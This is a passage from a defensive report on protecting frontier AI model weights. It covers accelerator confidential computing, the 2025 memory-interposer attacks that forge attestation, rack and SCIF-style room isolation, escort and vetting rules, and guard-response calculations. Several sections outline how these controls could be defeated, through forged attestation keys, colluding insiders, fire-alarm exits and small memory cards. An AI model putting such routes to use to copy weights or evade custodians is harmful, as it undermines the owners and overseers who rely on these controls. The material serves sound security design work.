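7. The accelerator decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory, computes with them and encrypts the results that it sends back.

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators encrypt both their connection to the processor and NVLink, the fast connection between accelerators. The paper describes the weights as always protected, including in the accelerator's memory.

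At that last point, "protected" means only that the hardware controls which programs may read the weights, which are in the accelerator's memory as plaintext (*CloakLM*, 2026). Encrypting that memory would slow down every access, and the chip reads the weights each time it produces output. Access control is a good defense against a hacked operating system, but it doesn't stop someone who can read the memory chips themselves. Reading them is hard because they are inside the package.

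Nvidia added these protections to an existing product line. Its engineers told ACM Queue that they had asked for the necessary features late in the hardware development of the H100, from the earlier Hopper generation. The H100's protection depends on a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, so anyone who can break the processor's protection can also undermine the H100's.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

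In 2025 academic teams published three such breaks: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory modules and their sockets and can monitor or change the traffic.

| Attack | Access it needed | Stated cost | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Brief access to the server's main board | Under €50 | Plaintext from memory protected by Intel's SGX; it also broke attestation on AMD's SEV |
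| WireTap | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | The attestation key of an Intel SGX machine, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys of up-to-date Intel machines; signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD |

SGX and SEV are Intel's and AMD's respective families of confidential computing features, and TDX is Intel's newer version for whole virtual machines. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. SecurityWeek reported that Battering RAM's interposer works only with DDR4, an older type of memory, but that the researchers expect a more advanced one to work with the current type, DDR5. WireTap also targeted DDR4 (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach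 to DDR5 and therefore to current servers.

The attacks exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under the same key. An observer who can't decrypt anything can still see when a value repeats, and with some knowledge of the program can sometimes work out what it is. Intel's earlier version for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version covers up to a terabyte. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

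These prices are far below the earlier estimate of about $170,000 that Chuang and colleagues cite for this kind of equipment. They built theirs from secondhand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The stated costs cover the equipment but not the months of skilled work behind the research. Even so, RAND's weakest grade of attacker has a total budget of $1,000, so the cost of the equipment will not keep anyone out.

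None of these attacks read a model's weights out of an accelerator. The danger to a model owner is that an attacker with an attestation key can sign a false report for an unprotected machine, and a key service that trusts the report would send that machine the data key. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the central part of this by passing Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer while running programs outside any protection. To steal weights this way, the attacker would also need an encrypted copy of the model and a connection to the key service, both of which are hard to get from outside an isolated network.

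Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel said that the first two attacks fall outside what its memory encryption is meant to protect against, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position and confirmed that the work extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel offers an integrity mode on newer processors that adds protection against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM. It also advises customers to find out how well a machine is physically protected before they trust it.

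This position is reasonable for a chipmaker whose customers keep servers in guarded buildings, but it means an operator can't use confidential computing as a reason to guard the rack less.

KU Leuven says that maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM and that it leaves no trace. It probably leaves none in the server's own software. But memory modules in ordinary servers can't be swapped while the machine is running, so the intruder has to shut it down or wait for a repair. A door log on a separate system, a broken seal and an unexplained restart would all be traces. The intruder can avoid leaving these traces by tampering with memory modules in the factory or during shipping, which the researchers also consider realistic.

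### Checking whose machine it is

After the attacks, some users of confidential computing began to check where a machine is as well as what it runs. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now and proposes a simple substitute. The organization that runs the machines reads each processor's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. When a machine asks for a key, the key service checks the manufacturer's certificate as usual, then looks for the organization's certificate for the same processor. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel TDX. The organization can revoke its certificates without waiting for the manufacturer.

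Intel and AMD have related schemes, but Sakurai points out that Intel's covers only Intel processors and that AMD's is meant for cloud providers. A company with a mix of servers would need something like TEE Anchor, or a plain list of the processors it owns.

This defeats an attacker who breaks a server at home and presents it as one of the company's. It doesn't help if someone opens the company's own rack, and Sakurai explicitly excludes such attackers. A key extracted from a listed machine carries that machine's identity, so false reports made with it would match the certificate until the company revoked it. WireTap extracted its key in 45 minutes, so one unsupervised repair could be long enough. The attacker's own server could then pass for the one in the rack wherever it can reach the key service.

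Locking the cabinet does not prevent a newer attack that uses only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. This gives attackers a second way to forge the reports that the key service relies on. The result covers one generation of chips, and an air gap would make the attack harder to deliver.

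### What SL5 asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want to remove the processor from the chain of trust. In their design, the accelerator blocks the server's access to accelerator memory before decrypting the weights, and it encrypts every result before the server can read it.

| What the draft requires | Where current chips stand |
|---|---|
| An identity built into the hardware, and accelerators that authenticate each other without relying on the server | Blackwell accelerators sign their own reports, but a verifier also relies on the processor's report, which TEE.fail could forge |
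| A key store that the server can't read | The virtual machine on the processor still handles the weights before the accelerator gets them |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | Blackwell's depends on the processor's protections |
| Encryption on every connection between accelerators | Blackwell encrypts NVLink; one multi-accelerator mode of the older Hopper chips leaves it unencrypted |
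| Signed firmware and signed programs only | Blackwell's verification of programs depends on the processor |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and memory | Outside the vendors' threat models |

The older mode in the fourth row is Protected PCIe, and NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from it to improve performance. The mode assigns the whole group of connected accelerators to one customer and treats the connections between them as private. This protects against other customers but not against someone who has opened the cabinet.

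Even when all programs are signed, an attacker who controls the server might leak data by running approved operations, each harmless alone, in an unusual order. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips have no defense against this. They see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks the order of operations, and in merging many operations into one program that the owner has verified as a whole. Merging needs no help from the chipmaker but makes the software harder to write.

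The draft lets operators choose a tamper-protection mechanism based on their own risk assessment, and mentions erasing sensitive data as one possible response to tampering. It also calls for buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Features such as tamper protection have to be designed in before the chip goes into production, so an AI company that wants them has to negotiate years in advance. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

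### Racks sold as a single machine

The most important new product here is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 accelerators and 36 processors. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on June 1 that it was going into mass production, with deliveries to customers later in the year. Nvidia says CoreWeave was the first AI cloud to get one running and validate it.

NVIDIA calls Vera Rubin the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* describes encryption across its high-speed connections. Blackwell systems can already protect groups of accelerators, but *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports a maximum group size of eight on the B300 system it tested. Vera Rubin's group of 72 makes the edge of the rack a much more natural security boundary. At 288 gigabytes per accelerator, the rack can hold ten copies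 of a 2-terabyte model, so a company could serve the model without unencrypted weights leaving the rack.

Training is harder to isolate at the rack because a frontier training run uses many racks that constantly exchange data over cables running through the hall. *The Serialized Bridge* leaves confidential computing over those longer network connections to future work. An operator who trains a model behind rack doors therefore has to protect the cables as well, and a room around all the racks may be simpler.

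Encrypted connections protect data from someone who taps a cable inside the rack, but not from someone who probes the memory. The 2025 attacks targeted Intel and AMD processors, so they aren't direct evidence about Vera, which is Nvidia's own design. Until independent researchers have tried similar attacks on Vera Rubin, a cautious operator should assume that its protections, like those of earlier generations, depend on keeping attackers physically away from the hardware.

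### Modules that hold the weights and release only results

RAND's proposed HSM-like device, which could run a model but not output its weights, would combine the door and the chip's defenses in one product. The idea still has support. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank areas of work on AI security for *AI Security Priorities* (2026). A tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective areas, which suggests the participants expect both to be expensive or slow. Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, is also a senior author of the 2026 report, so the ranking is not fully independent support for RAND's idea.

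Repairs are the hardest part of the design. If opening the enclosure erases the keys and voids the seal, nobody can replace a failed accelerator on site. The manufacturer could build in spares instead. Suppose a module has 72 accelerators, the model needs 64, and 3 percent fail each year. That is about two failures a year, so the eight spares would last between three and four years on average, close to when many owners would want newer hardware anyway. Power supplies and pumps could stay outside the enclosure, where technicians can reach them. A sealed rack therefore looks possible for serving a finished model, although other parts inside it would fail too.

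Isolation at the rack suits research less well, because people who study a model's internals or change its training code need to run new programs next to the weights, and every new program is a possible way to get the weights out. A module that accepts only a few fixed programs is safer but less useful to these researchers. Sabotage also remains a problem, because an enclosure that erases its keys when disturbed gives a saboteur an easy way to stop the model.

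### Which threats a locked rack stops

Without a sealed module, a well-run rack offers the following protection.

| Threat | Effect of rack isolation |
|---|---|
| A passer-by, a cleaner or another customer in the hall | Stops casual access and most planted USB devices |
| A thief who wants a drive | Usually stops a quick theft; encryption covers the rest if the key is elsewhere |
| Another customer's software on the same machines | A lock has no effect; confidential computing or dedicated machines stop most attempts |
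| Burglars with power tools | Delays them by minutes |
| A technician with permission to open the rack | No barrier; seals and a second person may reveal tampering |
| Parts altered before delivery | No effect |
| Attacks through software | No effect |
| Sabotage of shared power or cooling | No effect |
| Leaking signals | No effect unless the cabinet also has radio shielding, which the SL5 draft requires |

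A locked rack with encrypted drives is good value against the attackers in the first three rows, who have little time or no physical access to the machine. An insider or a foreign intelligence service would more likely act while the rack is open for authorized work, when a stronger lock doesn't help. The operator has to control who gets near the rack during a repair, what they bring and who watches them, and a cabinet in an open hall gives very little control over any of these.

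## Isolation at the room

A dedicated room has only a few ways in, so the operator can check every person and object before they reach the racks. The SL5 draft bases its rules for such rooms on the US intelligence agencies' standards for a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building where officials store, process and discuss closely held intelligence. A 2010 directive, ICD 705, sets the policy. The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICS 705-1, sets the requirements. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the details.

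Thiergart and colleagues substitute protected models and secrets for classified information and an internal clearance for the government's, and they have the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the finished room. They also apply only some of the rules, and which ones they apply depends on whether the owner fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, misbehaving models and the theft of research ideas.

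### Walls, openings and sensors

The perimeter of a SCIF consists of its walls, floor, ceiling, doors and any windows. Builders must attach the walls, floor and ceiling permanently to each other, and can't anchor a wall to a raised floor or a false ceiling. Many office walls stop at the false ceiling, so an intruder can lift a tile and climb over. The Intelligence Community also requires construction that shows damage if anyone cuts through it, including in the hidden spaces above the ceiling and below the floor.

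The walls can be light. KL Security's *SCIF Container Series* describes the simplest of the suggested designs, Wall A, as three layers of ordinary plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sealant along the edges. A burglar with a power saw would probably get through in minutes. The wall makes a quiet entry difficult and a noisy one leave traces, but the alarm and the guards have to detect and stop the intruder. Designs for more exposed rooms add plywood or steel mesh. All of these designs have been suggestions since 2012, so an operator can also build in concrete, which seems a sensible upgrade for a room that holds a frontier model.

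Thiergart and colleagues ban windows unless a safety code requires one, in which case it can't open and needs shielding against radio and light. Every duct, pipe and cable also makes a hole in the room's enclosure. American practice is to put steel bars across any opening larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimeters), since a small adult could squeeze through. Builders have to seal smaller gaps too, because a wire could fit through them.

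The draft sets the soundproofing at Sound Group 3 or 4. At the lower grade, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. The Intelligence Community requires soundproofing only where people discuss secret material, so it matters more in the offices where researchers talk about the model than in a noisy server hall. A room built to SCIF rules is not automatically secure against radio leaks, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. Adding a radio shield later costs much more than including it from the start.

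In a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors inside pick up anyone who comes through a wall. When a government contractor runs the SCIF, the alarm system needs a current certificate from UL, a private testing company, and any change to the system requires renewing the certificate.

An AI company that needs a secure room quickly may consider buying a prefabricated one. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims that their prefabricated rooms and containers meet SCIF standards "may not be accurate", and leaves it to the approving official to check them.

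### Open and closed storage

In closed storage, staff lock all protected material in government-approved safes when they aren't using it. NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's construction command, includes hard drives and other storage media in this rule. In open storage, the material can stay out on desks and in racks. Guards have 15 minutes to reach a closed-storage room and 5 to reach an open-storage room, because an intruder in closed storage still has to open a safe.

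A running AI hall is almost always open storage. Its drives are in use day and night, and its accelerators hold unencrypted weights whenever the model is loaded, so staff can never lock everything away. The hall could count as closed storage only if every rack were an approved safe, which is practically impossible because the racks need cooling. Staff can still keep backup drives, key shares and failed drives awaiting destruction in a safe inside the room, which adds a second barrier at little cost.

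Inside the United States, the Intelligence Community permits lighter construction and responses slower than the 5-minute limit if outer layers, such as a fence or a guarded lobby, make it likely that an intruder will be noticed before reaching the room. Thiergart and colleagues also call for outer layers, but give only the two basic response times.

Under ICS 705-1, badge readers and keypads can control the door of a SCIF while people are inside, but they aren't enough to secure it when it's empty. The last person out has to close a separate high-security lock and switch on the alarm. The alternative is to staff the hall at all hours. Keeping two people on duty takes 17,520 working hours a year, or about ten full-time employees at 1,700 hours each. Guards can respond faster to a room that is never empty, but the operator then has ten more people who spend time alone among the racks.

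### One repair visit, from entrance to exit

Suppose an accelerator fails and the manufacturer sends a technician to replace the tray that holds it. The operator has already moved the work to other racks and erased the keys. The technician doesn't bring the replacement tray, which arrived separately and has been inspected. This makes it harder for a corrupt technician to bring in a part prepared for a particular machine, although a part altered at the factory could still pass the inspection.

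The GCSB's *Product Maintenance and Repairs* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, recommends using cleared technicians who work on site, because they know how to protect any secret information they happen to see. Few manufacturers of AI hardware have technicians with an AI company's internal clearance, so the technician is more likely to be a visitor under escort.

Technicians leave their phones, watches and laptops in a locker at the entrance. The draft bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices, and a phone is all three and can also store data. A guard or a detector has to enforce the ban, because people forget that they have a phone in their pocket. Hearing aids and insulin pumps with radios need individual approval.

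The technician next reaches the mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, and opens the outer door with a badge and a second proof of identity, such as a PIN or a fingerprint. The inner door can open only after the outer door has closed and sensors have checked that only one person is inside. A stranger can't follow an employee in, and a stolen badge alone won't open the outer door. The false janitors at the Sumitomo Mitsui Bank would have needed real accounts in the access system, or help from someone who had one.

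Tools are harder to manage than badges. Screwdrivers can stay in the room permanently, so nobody has to bring any. The manufacturer's diagnostic laptop, however, has a large drive and has to connect to the machine. The operator should buy one, inspect it and never let it leave the room. Its software updates then have to go through the same checks as any other incoming data.

Inside, the escort stays with the technician and logs what happens. On a strict reading, the draft's two-person rule (two-person integrity) requires two cleared employees in addition to the visitor. This rule is the main defense against planted devices, but it works only if the escorts understand what they see. To a security guard, an interposer like those in the 2025 memory attacks looks like an ordinary part. American rules for nuclear weapons require each member of a pair to be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized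 step, and an AI company should require the same of its escorts. Giving them a photograph of a correctly assembled tray would also help.

When the technician leaves, the failed tray stays behind for destruction. Guards count the tools and search the technician for storage devices. The search will usually find a server drive but may well miss a memory card, since 2-terabyte cards smaller than a thumbnail are now on sale. However, copying a 2-terabyte model onto such a card at 100 megabytes per second takes more than five hours, so the escorts and the machines' blocked ports protect against this theft better than the search does.

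Afterward, the operator compares the visitor log with the repair order, the rack's door record and the alarm history. Since 2015, the American specifications have required a record of who switched off the alarm. They also provide for cameras covering the entrance, which give the operator independent evidence of who came and went without a camera near the racks.

ICS 705-1 requires compliance with fire and life-safety codes, so people must be able to get out quickly. An insider could therefore bypass much of the room's isolation by setting off the fire alarm and leaving with a drive in the crowd. The emergency exits should lead to an enclosed assembly point, at a safe distance, where guards can search people before they go home.

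### When the insider has the clearance

Every step of the visit depends on the two escorts who check it. If a foreign intelligence service recruits one, that escort knows the routine, chooses where to stand and can send the other to fetch a part. If it recruits both, they can plant a device, skip the search and record nothing unusual in the log.

Requiring a second person makes it harder for a foreign service to gain access by recruiting employees. Suppose 40 employees have the highest clearance, and the service has a 1-in-1,000 chance of recruiting each of them in a given year. The chance that it recruits at least one is about 3.9 percent, while the chance that it recruits at least two is about 0.08 percent, roughly fifty times lower. This overstates the benefit because it treats the recruitments as independent. The first recruit can help with the second by telling the service which colleague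 has gambling debts or by approaching a friend directly.

Rotating the pairs gives limited protection against two corrupt employees who are willing to wait. If a lottery pairs up all 40 employees for each shift, those two have a 1-in-39 chance of working together on any given shift and a more than 99 percent chance of doing so at least once in 200 shifts. Rotation does stop friendships from turning into complicity, and it prevents a pair from choosing its own date. The lottery works best for rare tasks, such as making a new copy of the weights, because two corrupt employees have few chances to be paired and the operator can draw the names an hour beforehand.

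A stronger remedy is to limit what the two people in the room can do. If they can't open a rack until someone elsewhere releases it, and can't get a decryption key at all, collusion between them is not enough to steal a readable model, though it may still be enough to sabotage one.

### Vetting without a government

The Task Force's vetting system has five Sensitivity Levels (SenL). The organization assigns one to every position based on how close the job comes to the weights and critical systems. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the background questionnaire for US security clearances, and the organization checks the answers against whatever sources it can lawfully use.

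| Level | Obligations added | Screening and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits; at SenL-1, new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring than at the levels below |
| SenL-4 | Notice of travel; acceptance of two-person approval | Interviews with the employee and with references |
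| SenL-5 | Special rules for weight custodians; restrictions after leaving the company | Intensive monitoring; new screening every 13 months |

SenL-5, the highest clearance, exempts people from the escort rule. The operator must either give it to many technicians, which enlarges the group that a foreign intelligence service can recruit from, or keep the group small and have its members spend much of their working time as escorts.

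Thiergart and colleagues call the system the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance. It is probably good at finding debts, criminal records and invented degrees. It is much weaker against an agent whom a foreign state has prepared for years, because the evidence would be in intelligence files that a company can't see. LBNL's *Requirements and Policies Manual* describes some of the ways a government clearance differs. Cleared staff at this national laboratory in Berkeley undergo continuous vetting, with automated checks of government and commercial records, and accept criminal liability for disclosing classified information. An AI company's employees also risk prison if they steal trade secrets, but an applicant who lies on a private questionnaire usually loses at most the job.

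Government vetting can miss a spy for years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests during that time. A company should assume that it will miss a spy too, since even an intelligence agency with full access to its own files did.

A company can't simply apply for government clearances. RAND explains that an applicant needs a sponsoring agency and official duties that require classified information, and a private company's weights are not classified by default. A classified contract is one way around this. Partnerships with government agencies may become another. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one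 form of help. Nevo also includes personnel security in a proposed national program to reach SL5.

Government help could come with conditions on nationality. Just Security recounts a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but left the idea out of an executive order because industry objected. Such a ban would exclude many of the people who build the models as well as some foreign agents. The Task Force's draft doesn't go that far, but it leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff abroad to an equal standard. It also leaves open how much monitoring is feasible under state laws, such as those of California, where several leading companies are based, and Illinois, whose biometric data law could affect even a fingerprint reader in the mantrap.

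### Who approves the room

An accrediting official must approve a government SCIF's concept and final design before construction starts, and later certifies the finished room. A separate site security manager supervises the work and must report violations of the security plan to the accrediting official within three business days. If the room can't meet a rule, the head of the agency has to approve a waiver, and other agencies then no longer have to accept the room for their own secrets.

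The SL5 draft removes most of this separation. A company's site security manager may accredit the room, and so could approve a project he or she supervised. A chief security officer is less involved in the construction but works for the same chief executive, who may want the hall running by the end of the quarter. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

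Self-accreditation alone probably gives little assurance to anyone outside the company. A self-accredited room can be excellent, and an honest internal inspection will find badly fitted doors and unsealed pipes. But a government, an insurer or a partner that sends its own weights there can't tell a careful approval from a hasty one. The UL certificate for alarms suggests a middle way, since a private laboratory does that check and the owner can't issue the certificate. An AI company could hire outside inspectors for the whole room, give them the right to refuse approval, and let a second team try to break in. The inspectors would also have a conflict of interest because the company pays them, though a smaller one than the site security manager's.

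### How well the rules fit an AI hall

The SCIF rules were written for offices, conference rooms and modest computer rooms. A frontier hall differs from these in how much heat it produces, how large it is and how often people have to repair it.

The room needs much smaller openings if water, rather than outside air, carries out the heat. At 120 kilowatts each, 100 racks produce 12 megawatts of heat. Removing all of it with outside air that warms by 15 degrees and moves through the ducts at 5 meters per second would require about 134 square meters of duct opening in each direction, all with bars, sound baffles and sensors. Water that warms by 10 degrees can carry the same heat through one supply pipe and one return pipe, each less than 40 centimeters wide. Water coils inside the room can cool the remaining hot air, so the only large duct left is the one that brings in fresh air for people.

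The two-person rule works less well in a large room. Two people in a small server room can hardly avoid watching each other, but in a hall with long rows of two-meter racks they can both be present, as the rule requires, and still be out of each other's sight for an hour. The operator can require them to stay in each other's view, or divide the hall into smaller rooms with their own doors. Dividing the hall also lets the alarm's motion detectors, which are useless where people are working, stay on in the rooms next door. The detectors may need careful placement in any case, because tall racks block their view and some types react to moving hot air.

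Repairs take the most staff. A site with 1,000 racks and five hands-on repairs per rack each year has 5,000 repairs a year, or almost 14 a day. If each repair takes two hours, including the checks at the door, and needs two escorts, the escorts alone work 20,000 hours a year, which requires about twelve full-time employees with the highest clearance. Grouping repairs reduces the number of visits but leaves expensive hardware idle for longer. As more computing time is lost, skipping a check becomes more tempting. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* describes a similar conflict after a break-in, when the cost of lost computing time complicates the decision to shut systems down.

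New equipment, such as a full rack weighing more than a tonne, doesn't fit through an entrance designed for people. The room therefore needs a second, larger mantrap for freight, and guards have to search crates as carefully as they search visitors. When the operator extends a running hall, ICS 705-1 requires construction workers who enter it to have clearances or escorts. The escort requirement may be waived if a barrier separates the building site from the protected area. An operator who builds the hall in sections, with a solid wall between the finished part and the next one, can therefore expand it without escorting hundreds of builders.

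Classified supercomputers show that much of this is possible. Venado, the Los Alamos machine that runs OpenAI's o3, is liquid-cooled and has several thousand processors. But the largest AI sites have hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and their owners replace hardware faster and depend more on outside contractors than a weapons laboratory does.

The Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing data center standards don't sufficiently cover checkpoints. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, analyzes threats and gaps but offers only basic recommendations. It carries out the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need a new version of ICD 705 with supplements for AI. Their team is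 now building mock SL5 data centers with frontier companies, according to MATS, a research training program. Timing real repairs in one of these would be more informative than any estimate.

Some specialists doubt that adding such measures to an existing hall can achieve much. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) treats the data center as a factory and derives its design from the losses an operator must prevent. One lesson it lists, from a security practitioner, is that a general-purpose data center with extra controls has "limited upside". The slides give no figures for this judgment, but the repair numbers are consistent with it. It is much easier to plan for pumps, power equipment and other high-maintenance machinery to sit outside the protected room than to move them there later.

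That layout keeps coolant and power technicians away from the weights and greatly reduces the number of escorts, but it leaves the pumps more exposed to sabotage.

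## Isolation at the building and site

Locking a room doesn't protect equipment outside it, such as a pump in the yard. In many commercial data centers, several customers share one building. A company that rents a room there can't choose the other tenants, and the landlord runs the lobby, loading dock, power and cooling. A company with a building to itself can control all of these. It can also fence the land, keep vehicles at a distance and start watching for intruders well before they reach the racks.

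Removing the other tenants probably helps most. In a building shared by 20 tenants with 50 badge holders each, a thousand people have a good reason to be in the corridors, so a guard can't treat an unfamiliar face as suspicious. A guard could do so if the building had only 150 badge holders, all working for one company. A tenant might also be a front for an intelligence service, which could rent the suite next door, legally bring in heavy crates and work all night on the other side of the wall. The service would also be close enough to pick up leaking signals, which weaken with distance.

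Leasing a whole building doesn't automatically bring these benefits. The landlord may keep a master key, or run the cameras and door locks from another city. The operator should take over both systems before any weights arrive.

### What an ordinary data center provides

The European standard for data center buildings, EN 50600, and its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 22237, sort the spaces on a site into protection classes according to who may enter.

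| Class | Who may enter | Typical spaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public, or almost anyone | Parking lot, reception |
| 2 | All authorized employees and visitors | Offices, general corridors |
| 3 | Specified employees and visitors; anyone else needs an escort | Loading area, power and cooling rooms |
| 4 | Specified employees with an identified need; anyone else needs an escort | Computer rooms with the most sensitive equipment |

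The owner assigns each space a class based on a risk assessment. In a well-planned building the classes nest, so nobody can walk straight from the street into a Class 4 room. An AI hall that follows the SL5 draft is stricter than Class 4, because Class 4 allows an authorized employee to work alone.

The same standards separately rate how well power and cooling keep running when something breaks, using availability classes that are also numbered from 1. Buyers can easily confuse the two sets of classes, but a data center in the top availability class may still have a side door that a burglar can open in a minute.

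The protection classes mainly cover who is allowed in, so a designer needs another source for how long a door will withstand an attack. EN 1627, the European test standard for burglar-resistant doors and windows, gives these times. A door in resistance class RC3 must withstand five minutes of work with tools such as a crowbar, and an RC4 door must withstand ten minutes with heavier tools, including saws and a cordless drill.

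### Fences, distance and deliveries

A fence delays a fit intruder by seconds. *Path Analysis* (2011), a training exercise from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, gives times for a theft from a reactor site. The thief needs 10 seconds to climb the outer wall, 124 seconds to cross the ground behind it and 195 seconds to break through the wall of the fuel vault. The outer wall also has only a 1 percent chance of detecting anyone, so it provides almost nothing beyond a clear legal boundary. A fence becomes useful when it has sensors and open, lit ground behind it, where a camera can confirm what triggered the sensors.

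Distance matters more against vehicles and explosives. The peak pressure of a blast depends on the distance divided by the cube root of the size of the charge, so a truck with eight times as much explosive as a car produces the same pressure from twice as far away. Barriers that stop a truck at the outer edge of the site can protect a building better than thicker walls, but the clear ground between them and the building takes up land. A building of 100 by 200 meters covers 2 hectares, while a site with 100 meters of clear ground on every side of it covers 12 hectares.

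On a dedicated site, delivery trucks can unload at a separate receiving building near the gate. Staff inspect the crates there and move the contents to the data hall in the operator's own vehicle, so the driver never gets near the protected building. Generators, transformers and chillers can have their own yard with its own entrance, so that fuel delivery drivers don't use the same entrance as the accelerators.

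Most of this is hard to add later. Thiergart and colleagues want the outer layers to influence the choice of site and the layout of the building. In the Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, an advisory board of security professionals recommends involving security staff before the company buys land or signs a lease. Those staff should assess the jurisdiction and the neighbors, including likely future ones. A site beside a public road with a hotel overlooking it may be very expensive to secure, even if the land is cheap.

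Keeping a site's location secret adds little protection. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that large data centers are hard to hide. An AI site that draws hundreds of megawatts also needs conspicuous power lines.

### Whether the guards arrive in time

An alarm is only useful if the intruders still have more work ahead of them than the guards need to arrive:

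delay remaining after the alarm > response time

Suppose burglars need 3 minutes to get from the fence to the room, 4 minutes to breach the room and 3 minutes to open the rack. The guards take 5 minutes to respond, the longest the SCIF rules allow for an open-storage room. Each sensor is at the start of the task it covers.

| Where the alarm goes off | Delay remaining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 minutes | Guards arrive with 5 minutes to spare |
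| Room wall | 4 + 3 = 7 minutes | Guards arrive with 2 minutes to spare |
| Rack | 3 minutes | Guards arrive 2 minutes late |

The room wall is the last place where an alarm comes in time, which security engineers call the critical detection point. If the sensors at the fence and the room each detect 90 percent of intruders, and they fail independently, the chance of timely detection is

1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.99

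A perfect sensor on the rack would not raise this number unless the guards could arrive in under 3 minutes or the rack could withstand an attack for more than 5 minutes.

Real intruders and guards don't keep to a timetable. Sandia developed a model for nuclear sites in the 1970s that allows for this, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, or EASI. Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, gives the formula. For three sensors, in slightly simpler notation, it is

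P(I) = A₁R₁ + (1 − A₁)A₂R₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)A₃R₃

More sensors add more terms of the same form. The symbols mean the following:

- P(I) is the probability of interruption, the chance that guards reach the intruders before they finish.
- A is the chance of an alarm at a given sensor. It equals D × C, where D is the chance that the sensor detects the intruders and C is the chance that the message gets through to the guards.
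- R is the chance that the guards arrive in time if that sensor is the one that alerts them.
- The factors (1 − A) are the chances that the earlier sensors failed to raise an alarm.

To find R, EASI treats the remaining delay and the response time as independent and normally distributed. It uses the approximation

R = eˣ / (1 + eˣ), with x = 1.7 × (mean delay − mean response time) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two times. If every time in the example has a standard deviation of 30 percent, R is about 0.98 at the fence, 0.83 at the room wall and 0.13 at the rack. With perfect communication and 90 percent detection at all three points, P(I) is about 0.95. The chance that the burglars succeed is then about 5 percent, compared with 1 percent in the simple calculation. More than half of the difference comes from the few cases in which the fence detects the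 burglars but slow guards or fast burglars use up the five-minute margin. The rest comes from the two-minute margin at the room wall.

The chance of timely detection also depends on how alarms reach the guards. If C is 0.95 and each alarm travels separately, the chance in the simple calculation falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. If all the sensors share one cable that fails 5 percent of the time, it falls to 0.94. If an intruder cuts that cable, it falls to zero unless the guards treat a dead line as an alarm, as they should.

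### What to improve first

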